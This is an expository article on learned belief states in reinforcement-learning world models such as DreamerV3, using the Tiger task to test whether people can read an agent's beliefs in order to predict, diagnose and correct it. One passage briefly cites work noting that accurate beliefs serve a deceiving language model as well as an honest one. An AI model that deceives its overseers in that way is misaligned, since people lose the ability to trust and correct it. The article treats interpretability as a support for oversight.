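# Learned belief states in world models as a way for people to judge an agent's behaviour

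## Belief states, world models and how they are learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Often the program cannot observe everything relevant to its next action. A driving system, for example, cannot see a cyclist behind a parked van. The program must then act on an estimate of what it cannot see. Researchers call this estimate a belief state when it gives a probability to each possibility.

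Engineers once wrote the rules for computing belief states by hand. Many newer systems learn a substitute inside a world model, a neural network that summarises past observations and predicts the results of actions. The summary, called the latent state, is a long vector of numbers, and no one decides beforehand what each number means. If people could read it, they might foresee what the system will do, find out why it failed, or correct it in time. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible, and much of the disagreement stems from how a world model learns its latent state.

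### Acting on partial information

The agent is the part of the system that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions based on the agent's current internal state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor just below 1 that makes rewards further in the future count for less.

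If the agent always knows the true state, the task is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If the agent receives only partial or noisy observations of the state, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought this framework from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions that connect them. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

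Their opening example is a robot in an office building whose wheels slip and whose sensors mistake one kind of junction for another. It might be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single best guess would throw that doubt away, and with it any reason to go and read a sign on the wall. So the agent keeps a whole probability distribution $b$ over states, and after each action and observation it computes a new one by Bayes's rule:

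$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent begins with a belief of one third on each of the identical squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It does not see the goal, so its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east, again without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think that it is in the fourth square, even though it has seen only squares that look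 identical.

The belief is also all the agent needs to keep, a property statisticians call sufficiency. The formula uses no history beyond the old belief, the last action and the new observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same forecast of everything to come, and a policy gains nothing by distinguishing them. This turns a POMDP back into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. However, $T$ and $O$ must be correct. A belief computed from a wrong model is still a valid probability distribution, but it no longer gives the true probabilities.

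### The Tiger task

The standard toy problem in this field also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the task restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

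Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the update reduces to reweighting. Start from a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. A growl from the left gives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.50}{0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.50} = 0.85$$

and another growl from the left gives $0.7225 / 0.745 \approx 0.97$. The payoff of opening the right-hand door follows at each stage. At a belief of 0.85 it is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$.

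| Growls on the left minus growls on the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

After one growl, the tiger is probably on the left, and an agent that acted on the most probable state would open the right-hand door and lose 6.5 on average. With only one action left, opening that door is better than listening when $10b - 100(1-b) > -1$, which requires a belief $b$ above 0.90.

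With more time, listening has a further advantage because it improves the next choice. Suppose the agent has heard one growl on the left and has two actions remaining. If it opens the right-hand door immediately, it loses 6.5 on average, the tiger moves, and its best last action is to listen, for an average total of −7.5. If it listens first, it loses 1. With probability 0.745 it hears the growl on the left again and can then open the right-hand door for an average gain of 6.7. With probability 0.255 it hears the growl on the right, its belief that the tiger is on the left returns to 0.50, and it does best to listen once more. The average total for listening first is about +3.7.

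For an agent that starts completely uncertain and plays indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

In this solution, the observations left, right, left, left lead to the same belief as left, left, so the agent can keep a running count of the difference between lefts and rights instead of a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a small graph, with a pointer to the current node, can then produce the optimal behaviour. This matters for anyone who hopes to read beliefs out of an agent, because the agent acts exactly as it would with the correct belief without storing the number 0.97 anywhere.

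### Why exact beliefs run out

The Tiger task has two states, but a room in which each of thirty objects may be present or absent has more than a billion. An exact belief about the room is a list of more than a billion probabilities, which the agent must recompute at every step. Planning over beliefs is harder still, because a plan must include a response to every possible observation. Even the Tiger task, with three actions and two observations, has 14,348,907 distinct four-step plans. Exact algorithms reduce the number by discarding plans that are not the best for any belief, but this helps only to a limited extent. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) describes computing an optimal policy over beliefs as generally intractable for all but the simplest tasks. The paper still uses the Tiger task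 to study learned agents, because the right answer is available there for comparison.

An agent that learns from camera images isn't given $T$, $O$, or even a list of the states. It must simultaneously learn a set of hidden variables, the rules by which they change, and a way to infer them from pixels. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* with an agent called PlaNet. Its model of the environment is a non-linear neural network, so PlaNet cannot directly compute the posterior, the distribution over hidden variables given the observations. Bayes's rule would require the total probability of the observations, which means integrating over every sequence of hidden states that could have produced them.

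### Variational inference and the ELBO

Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. An encoder network takes in the data and outputs the parameters of a distribution $q$ from that family, and training adjusts the network until $q$ is as close to the true posterior as the family allows. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2022) note in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-Cost Approach for Improving Exploration* that researchers typically view the world model as variational inference on a POMDP.

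The training objective takes only a few lines to derive. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent state. The model $p$ assumes that each latent state depends on the previous one and the previous action, and that each observation depends on the current latent state:

$$p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; p(o_t \mid z_t)$$

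A good model gives high probability to what the agent in fact observed, so the quantity to maximise is $\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})$. That requires the integral over all $z_{1:T}$. Multiply and divide inside the integral by $q$, and it becomes an average over samples from $q$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})}\right]$$

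The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. If $q$ also factorises over time, the logarithm of the products splits into a sum:

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents this objective as the common training scheme of modern world models, regardless of network architecture. The reconstruction term, $\log p(o_t \mid z_t)$, is high when the latent state holds enough information to reproduce the observation. The KL term compares the posterior, which uses the current observation, with the prior, which does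 not, and is large when the observation requires a big revision. Training therefore improves the prior's predictions and discourages the posterior from recording details that could not be predicted from the past.

The Tiger task illustrates the balance between reconstruction and the KL term. Let $z$ be the tiger's side, with an even prior and one growl from the left. The log-probability of that growl is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. If $q$ puts 0.85 on the left, which is the correct belief, the reconstruction term is −0.423 and the KL term is 0.270. The ELBO is then −0.693, which equals the log-probability and is the highest value it can reach. If $q$ puts 1 on the left, reconstruction improves to −0.163, but the KL term rises to 0.693 and the ELBO falls to −0.856. If $q$ stays at 0.50 after the growl, the KL term is zero, but reconstruction drops to −1.030, and so does the ELBO.

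*Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a review of the method, explains that the gap between the log-probability of the data and the ELBO equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. For a given model, the ELBO is therefore highest when $q$ matches that posterior. In the Tiger task $q$ can match it perfectly, because $q$ can take any value between 0 and 1. World models used in practice usually can't achieve this. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026), a paper on the statistics of earnings, notes that a flexible family of distributions should keep the gap small, while a restricted one, such as Gaussians, may leave a substantial gap. PlaNet's encoder was restricted further, to Gaussians with no correlations between dimensions.

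The "true posterior" here is the posterior under the learned model $p$. If the ELBO had no gap, the agent would draw the right conclusions from its model, but the model could still be wrong about the world.

### One time step of DreamerV3

PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), whose latent state combines a deterministic memory $h$ with a random part $z$. Hafner and colleagues combined the two because each has a weakness on its own. If the latent state evolves deterministically, the model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit the model's errors. If every transition is random, the model has difficulty retaining information over many steps, because the information must pass through a fresh random draw at each one. In their experiments, planning worked well only with both parts.

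The best-known agent with this design is DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations.

1. The memory moves forward: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The function $f$ is a recurrent neural network, and it has not yet seen the current observation.
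2. From the memory alone, the model produces the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, its forecast of the random part.
3. The observation arrives. The encoder combines it with the memory to produce the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$.
4. The model draws a sample $z_t$ from the posterior.
5. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the decoder reconstructs the observation, while small networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.
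6. The policy reads the same pair and chooses the action: $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

Suppose such an agent plays the Tiger task, has heard one growl on the left, and listens again. A well-trained prior should then assign a probability of 0.745 to another growl from the left, as calculated above. After the growl, the posterior can concentrate on what the agent heard. At the next step, $f$ uses the sampled $z_t$ to update the memory $h$, and observations can reach $h$ only through this sample. It is not obvious which of these quantities should be called the "belief".

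$z$ was a vector of Gaussian variables in PlaNet, but in DreamerV3 it is a vector of categorical variables, each of which takes one code from a fixed set. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each variable's distribution, so that no code has a probability of zero and neither the prior nor the posterior can become completely certain.

DreamerV3's loss function, the quantity that training minimises, is based on the ELBO but differs from it in ways that affect what the latent state holds. The prediction loss covers the reward and the continuation of the episode as well as the observation. The KL term appears twice, as a dynamics loss and a representation loss. The dynamics loss holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it, at full weight. The representation loss holds the prior fixed and moves the posterior towards it, at a tenth of the weight, so training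 mostly improves the forecast and only slightly makes the posterior easier to predict. Both losses switch off when the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, which prevents the model from making its latent states easy to predict by removing their information. One growl in the Tiger task moves the correct belief by only 0.27 nats. If the prior and posterior differed by that little, both KL losses would be switched off and the model would have to learn from the prediction loss alone.

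DreamerV3 learns its behaviour inside the world model. The model simulates 16 steps ahead from latent states that the agent reached in real play, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to high estimated returns. When the trained agent acts in the real environment, it samples each action from the policy without looking ahead. PlaNet had no policy network, and instead ran a new search for a good sequence of actions at every step.

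In both agents, the policy chooses actions using samples from the latent distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that most agents with world models use either a single draw from the latent distribution or its mean, and so make little use of the distribution itself. If $z$ stood for the tiger's side, a single draw would be "left" or "right" and would not show whether it was drawn with probability 0.85 or 0.97. The policy would have to get its degree of confidence from $h$.

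The field has since moved on to other architectures. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It has a new objective and architecture, and it learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from recorded data. Li and colleagues list world models that run on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, and on diffusion models, the kind behind image generators. But researchers still study DreamerV3, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), and its small set of clearly separate parts makes it a convenient place to look for a belief.

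### Decoders, probes and imagined rollouts

A person sees the latent state only through a read-out, which may be a picture, a probability, the answer to a question or a simulated future. Each kind is produced differently.

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state into something people recognise, such as an image. DreamerV3 has one because reconstruction is part of its training. When Hafner and colleagues cut off each learning signal in turn, they found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. The policy never receives the decoded image, however. PlaNet's planner did not use decoded images either; it worked from predicted rewards in latent space, so deleting the decoder from either agent after training would not change its behaviour.

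A probe is a small model that researchers train on frozen latent states to predict a specific fact, such as the position of an object. For the Tiger task, they would record $h$, $z$ and the tiger's true side over many episodes, then train a classifier to predict the side from $h$ and $z$. If the classifier succeeds on new episodes, the latent state carries information about the tiger's side. Kuo and colleagues, who call this technique decoding, caution that it measures only correlation.

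An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states that the world model generates without new observations. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model simulates. The model starts from a current latent state, takes an action, updates $h$, draws $z$ from the prior instead of the posterior, and repeats. The decoder can turn each step into an image, producing a video of the expected future. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five frames of an unseen video and the full list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. Those actions came from the recording, but the policy has to supply them when a rollout is meant to forecast the agent's own behaviour.

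Each rollout is a single draw, so a person who watches only one learns that an outcome is possible under the model but very little about how likely it is. After one growl on the left, for example, about three rollouts in four should continue with another growl from the left and the fourth with one from the right. Rollouts also run for many steps, whereas the KL term in the ELBO compares prior and posterior only one step ahead. In their work on PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues observed that, for a model of limited capacity, the best one-step predictor is in general not the best predictor over many steps. They devised an extra objective, latent overshooting, that trains the longer predictions directly. It helped several of the models they tried, but their final agent did not use it.

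## What it would mean for a learned belief to be interpretable

Papers on world models use the word "belief" for at least three different things. A person who has identified one of them in an agent may still know little about the others, so whether a belief is interpretable depends on which one is meant.

### Three meanings of "belief"

One meaning of "belief" is the Bayesian posterior under the true rules of the task. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, calls this the exact belief state. It is well defined even if no agent computes it.

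Other researchers use "belief" to mean the model's distribution over the random part $z$ at a single step. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), for instance, describes $z$ as "a compact belief over the current hidden state".

The word can also refer to the whole latent state, $h$ and $z$ together, which the policy takes as input. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) and *ELVIS* (2026), a paper on planning from images, both use it this way. *DreamReg* (2026), which applies a Dreamer-style model to aligning ultrasound scans, uses "belief state" both for the pair and for $h$ alone.

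The Tiger task shows how much these can differ. Suppose a well-trained DreamerV3-style agent has heard two growls from the left.

| What people call the belief | Its content after two growls from the left |
|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.97 that the tiger is on the left |
| Distribution over $z$ | About 0.99 that the latest sound came from the left |
| Latent state, $h$ and $z$ | A vector of numbers that implies 0.97 but need not contain it |

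*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes $h$ as the agent's encoded history and $z$ as an encoding of current sensory information given that history. Here that information is the sound of a growl. The distribution over $z$ can therefore be concentrated almost entirely on one value, but this indicates near-certainty about the sound, not about whether a tiger is present.

The 0.97 comes from combining the two parts, since $h$ doesn't include the second growl until the next update. A person can check this number by having the model simulate opening the left-hand door many times. The tiger should appear in about 97 rollouts out of 100. If the model simulates listening again instead, only about 83 rollouts in 100 should continue with a growl from the left, because listening is only 85% accurate ($0.97 \times 0.85 + 0.03 \times 0.15 \approx 0.83$). Both figures reflect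 the same belief, so the person must know which action the model simulated to interpret them.

Training does not guarantee this division of labour. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) shows that DreamerV3's way of balancing its two KL losses can cause posterior collapse in environments with chance events, where the posterior over $z$ stays close to the prior and $z$ carries little information about the observation. A collapsed model of the Tiger task would not record the growl in $z$, and $h$ could not count it either, because sounds reach $h$ only through $z$.

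Letting $z$ stand for the tiger's side instead of the sound doesn't solve the problem, as Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018) explain in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*. In the usual training scheme, the model infers each $z_t$ from a sample of $z_{t-1}$, and some of the uncertainty about the present can "leak" into that earlier sample. Suppose the model draws "left" after the first growl. The tiger doesn't move, so at the second growl the distribution over $z$ puts all the probability on "left". The first draw could have been "right", but recovering that uncertainty requires redrawing the whole sequence. Gregor and colleagues therefore distinguish the belief, which is a distribution, from a code that contains enough information to reconstruct it, and they train their own model to produce such a code.

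A latent state may not fully encode a belief, or may encode a good deal besides. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual ways of training recurrent memories, including those in earlier Dreamer models, do not guarantee that the memory keeps what the agent needs to maximise reward. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the compressed belief as only "a standard reading" of a recurrent policy's memory, and offers another, that the memory encodes how future reward would change if the state changed slightly. If so, a person would be wrong to read the numbers in that memory as probabilities.

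### Five tests

"Interpretable" is just as ambiguous as "belief". It can mean that a learned belief passes any of these tests:

1. **Accuracy.** It matches the correct belief.
2. **Readability.** People can read it in terms they already know, such as "tiger on the left, 97%".
3. **Tracking.** It follows how the world really changes, including over many steps and in conditions unlike those of training.
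4. **Influence.** It drives the agent's actions, so that a different belief would lead to different behaviour where it should.
5. **Usefulness.** Seeing it helps a person judge the agent.

Kuo and colleagues use "interpretable" mainly to mean accurate. They train one network to translate learned states into correct beliefs and another to translate those beliefs back, then check whether the translated states match and still earn the same reward. The return translation matters because an agent that stored its entire history would pass the first translation, since the correct belief can always be computed from the full history.

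In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a similar list for language models, in which an internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. They argue that accuracy or coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief. They want belief measurement to help people predict models and detect deception, but they do not separately require that seeing the belief improve a person's judgement of the model.

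*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) arranges claims about world models as a cumulative ladder, starting with consistent states, then correct responses to interventions, and finally better decisions. The five tests above are not cumulative, because an agent can act on an inaccurate belief, and that belief may be what a supervisor most needs to see.

### Why passing one test does not mean passing the next

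An accurate belief may be too large for a person to read, like the billion-entry belief about a room with thirty objects. A designer could display thirty separate probabilities instead, but that would leave out how the objects' presence is related. If the keys and the wallet are equally likely to be both in the room or both missing, the display shows 0.50 for each. It shows the same if exactly one of them is there and each is equally likely to be the one. A robot sent to fetch both should act differently in the two cases.

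A familiar label can also misdescribe what the state encodes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that other researchers had trained to tell which statements a language model took to be true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which suggests that "true" was a poor label for what the probes had found.

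A read-out that is accurate in training and perfectly clear can still become wrong when the world changes. Kuo and colleagues also study a version of the Tiger task in which the tiger switches sides with probability 0.9 at every step. If listening is still right 85% of the time, a first growl from the left gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The tiger's likely move lowers this to 0.22 before the next sound, and a second growl from the left raises it only to 0.62. An agent that had learned its beliefs with a stationary tiger would still report 0.97 after both growls. It would expect to gain 6.7 by opening the right-hand door, but would lose about 32 on average.

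Pictures have the same weakness. *WorldExam* (2026), a benchmark for world models that generate video, found that models controlled through language scored almost identically on general visual measures, between 79.64 and 81.04, but their average task scores ranged from 39.85 to 65.02. A person comparing the videos by how good they looked would have learned little about which model to trust.

A learned belief can track the world accurately without influencing the policy. Imagine a Tiger agent whose world model is perfect but whose policy always listens twice and then opens the door opposite the latest growl. The two growls agree about three times in four, and the agent then does exactly what the best policy would do. When they disagree, the latent state correctly implies a 0.50 probability that the tiger is behind either door, and a probe would show this, but the policy opens a door anyway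 and loses 45 on average. Someone who had watched only the episodes in which the growls agreed would conclude that the belief determined the agent's actions.

A correlation between beliefs and actions is weak evidence that the beliefs drive the actions. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026), on robots that manipulate objects, reports a correlation of 0.87 between the similarity of belief states and the similarity of future actions. One would expect this if the beliefs drove the actions, but also if both merely responded to the same scene. Changing the internal state directly gives better evidence, provided the experimenter measures how the agent's actions change. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit the internal states of three world models, including DreamerV3, and measure how long each correction lasts in later predictions. They hold the actions fixed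 to make the comparison fair, so their results don't show whether the edits would change what the policy chooses.

Finally, even when a belief drives an agent's actions, an observer may learn little from it about what the agent will do next, because actions also depend on goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would behave quite differently. The Tiger task has a milder version of the problem. With one action left and a belief of 0.85, the agent should listen, because opening a door has the higher expected reward only when the belief is above 0.90. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 10 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.45 and the agent should open the door. A supervisor who sees 0.85 but doesn't know the penalty cannot tell which action to expect, and the read-out doesn't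 include the rewards the policy was trained on.

### What judging an agent involves

Whether a read-out is useful also depends on the judgement a person is making. To predict the next action, the person needs the agent's present belief and some idea of how the policy responds to it, such as how sure the agent must be before it opens a door. Even then, the person may only be able to give the action a probability, because agents like DreamerV3 sample their actions.

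Failures that look the same from outside can need different repairs. To find the cause of one, people need a record of the agent's past beliefs and something to compare them with. Suppose the agent opened the right-hand door and met the tiger. If it had heard two growls from the left and its belief that the tiger was there was 0.97, it was unlucky, because a perfect agent with that belief would also meet the tiger about three times in a hundred. If it held the same belief after a single growl, the world model gives too much weight to one sound. A belief of 0.50 just before the door opened would suggest a fault in the policy, or a read-out that shows something the policy doesn't use.

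People deciding whether to rely on an agent must judge how it will behave over many future episodes, so a single belief, however clear, is weak evidence. They need to know how often the agent has been right when it was 97% sure, and whether it built that record in conditions like those it will face. The agent's own uncertainty may be a poor guide. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts can drift towards familiar states, where the estimated uncertainty falls even as the predictions diverge further from what would really happen.

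To step in, a supervisor needs a forecast of the agent's actions early enough to prevent a harmful one, and a sense of what would be lost by interrupting needlessly. The supervisor also needs some advantage over the agent, because a person who knows only what a well-functioning agent knows has no reason to overrule it. For example, a person who can see a striped tail under the right-hand door should stop an agent that is 97% sure the tiger is on the left. The read-out of the agent's belief lets the person catch the mistake before the door opens.

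### Which tests each view relies on

Researchers who think that learning to predict already makes an agent's state readable put most weight on accuracy and tracking. They reason that if a state supports correct predictions of everything that can follow, it must contain what the correct belief contains. In their view, a decoder or probe can then translate the state into a form people can read.

Those who warn that a readable state can mislead a supervisor treat its influence on the policy as the decisive test. A clear and accurate read-out that the policy ignores may be worse than none, because it gives the supervisor a reason for confidence unrelated to the agent's behaviour. They also want usefulness tested with people rather than inferred from how sensible the read-out looks.

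The remaining view is that designers have to build the meaning in, starting by making the belief readable. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, replaces an opaque memory with two quantities, one for what the agent believes and one for how certain it is. The policy takes these as input in place of the raw memory, which is meant to ensure that the belief also influences the agent's actions. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, go further with agents built on language models. A separate module computes the exact posterior from a given model of the task, and the language model chooses actions from that posterior alone. An operator can inspect the same probabilities at every step. The mathematical guarantees they prove for this arrangement no longer hold if the language model also sees the raw history, because it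 could then act on something other than the belief the operator sees.

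## The case that learning to predict makes an agent's beliefs readable

To predict what it will observe next, an agent must keep the information from its past observations that bears on the future. Suppose a driving system is forecasting the next few seconds of video, and a cyclist has just ridden behind a parked van. The system's latent state must then contain some information about the cyclist, even if no one trained the system to detect cyclists. Researchers who hold this view expect that people who look for this information in the latent state will be able to find it.

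### Prediction and compression

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, give a mathematical version of the first step. Suppose the agent can update a summary of its history one step at a time, and the summary supports the same forecast of the next reward and observation as the full history does, whatever action the agent takes. They prove, generalising an earlier result, that the best policy using only this summary then earns as much reward as the best policy using the full history.

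In the Tiger task, a person could calculate the agent's belief from its forecast. If $b$ is the believed probability that the tiger is on the left, the probability of hearing the next growl on the left is $0.85b + 0.15(1-b)$, or $0.15 + 0.7b$. A forecast of 0.745 therefore means that the belief is 0.85. This works because different beliefs lead to different forecasts. If the growls had nothing to do with the tiger's position, the forecast would be 0.50 whatever the belief, and only a forecast of what lies behind a door would reveal the belief.

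A state that stored the full history would also predict well, but it would be hard to read. The KL penalty is meant to favour something more compact. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, derived the objective of Dreamer, the ancestor of DreamerV3, from a trade-off between two amounts of information:

$$\max\; I\big(s_{1:T};\,(o_{1:T}, r_{1:T}) \mid a_{1:T}\big) \;-\; \beta\, I\big(s_{1:T};\, i_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}\big)$$

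Here $s_t$ is the latent state, $r_t$ is the reward, and $i_t$ is an index identifying the recorded image. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours states that predict the observations and rewards. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises information that the states take from the images. Hafner and colleagues show that the KL divergence between posterior and prior, summed over time, is an upper bound on that information, so penalising the divergence limits how much the states take.

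The prior already includes everything the memory can predict, so the penalty applies only to new information. The next image of the parked van adds almost nothing to the penalty if the memory still holds the van, but if the memory has lost it, the encoder must extract it again and the model is penalized again. The penalty therefore encourages the model to remember things that last.

However, the agent is penalised for taking information in, not for keeping it. A Tiger agent that remembers "left, right, left, left" in full incurs no larger a penalty than one that remembers only that left leads by two, and both make the same forecasts. Any pressure to merge such histories must come from elsewhere, such as the limited size of $h$. *VIGOR* (2026), a paper on agents that must cope with unfamiliar visuals, points out a related gap in DreamerV3. DreamerV3's KL losses compare prior and posterior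 within a single stream of observations, so they do not directly push two differently coloured views of the same scene towards the same latent state.

An agent trained on reward alone has less need to form a belief. Once a Tiger agent has heard two more growls on the left than on the right, its policy only needs to open the right-hand door. To predict the next growl, the agent must also represent the 0.83 probability that it will come from the left. Lambrechts and colleagues note that a recurrent network with an optimal policy must have learned a summary sufficient for acting, but that summary may not support every forecast a person might want. Kuo and colleagues describe reward-trained agents that act almost optimally without compact, interpretable beliefs. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer's world model to predict only rewards, the agent did poorly, though they suggest that more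 experience might have helped.

### Two early systems

The idea that agents should learn beliefs by predicting predates Dreamer. Two systems from 2018 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but their designers examined what the learned states contained.

Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, argued that a network trained only on reward would probably remember features of the past or compute simple heuristics, because updating a belief requires a model of the environment. Their agent, DVRL, learns such a model and represents its belief as a set of particles. Each particle is one guess about the hidden state, with a memory $h$, a random part $z$ and a weight $w$. At every step, the agent resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, draws a new $z$ for each from the encoder, and updates each $h$. It then computes the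 new weights:

$$w = \frac{p(z \mid h, a)\; p(o \mid h, z, a)}{q(z \mid h, a, o)}$$

Here $h$ is the particle's memory before the update. A particle gains weight when its $z$ is likely under the model and when that $z$ explains the observation. The denominator corrects for the encoder already having the observation as input. In the Tiger task, after one growl from the left, particles with the tiger on the left should hold about 85% of the total weight. A second recurrent network condenses the particles into one vector for the policy. The logarithm of the average weight estimates the ELBO. Igl and colleagues trained the agent on this estimate and on reward together, so that the state would be useful for the task as well as for predicting observations.

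DVRL played ten Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. It scored significantly higher than a comparable recurrent agent on five games and slightly but significantly lower on one. In *Pong*, DVRL averaged 18.2 and the recurrent agent averaged 6.3. In further tests on one game, DVRL performed worse without the ELBO or with only one particle.

Decoded images gave a more direct view of the state. The model could show which pins were missing in *Bowling* even when the current frame was blank, and it predicted the approximate position of the ball in *Pong*. In *Ms. Pac-Man* it had trouble showing the ghosts and which fruits had already been eaten. The images were weighted averages over all the particles, so they are hard to interpret where the particles differ. If half the weight put a ghost on the left and half put it on the right, the image would show two faint ghosts.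 Igl and colleagues took their results as evidence that the particles approximate a belief under the learned model, but did not compare the particles with a correct posterior.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, asked what an agent must learn to predict in order to form a belief. The last few frames nearly determine the next one, so training a network to predict one step ahead does little to make it store anything older. This is a problem even though one-step prediction is enough in principle, because a model can chain its one-step forecasts into forecasts of any length. They therefore trained their agent to predict frames many steps ahead. A recurrent network turned the observations into a belief vector, a second network advanced that vector using only the agent's actions, and a variational model generated the distant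 frame.

One test of the belief vector used a simulated city of randomly placed coloured blocks, where the agent saw only a first-person view. Separate networks, which did not affect the agent's training, learned to decode the agent's position and a top-down map of the city from the vector. The decoded map filled in as the agent encountered new buildings, and it kept those that had gone out of view. Predicting further ahead improved both position and map, up to a point. A contrastive method, which trains the network to tell the true future frame from others, gave the most accurate positions but poor maps, while the generative model gave the best maps.

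This is good evidence that prediction can put a map into a state that no one designed to hold one. It is weaker evidence for compression, because the belief vector itself had no KL penalty. One version of the agent stored every past input, so it probably had the information for a good map, but Gregor and colleagues found its maps harder to decode. They concluded that a belief state should be compact and easy to access. The agent in the city also followed a fixed, handwritten policy. In other environments, where Gregor and colleagues trained the belief on reward as well, maps became harder to decode. They could not tell whether the agent was failing to form the map or representing it in a way that kept changing.

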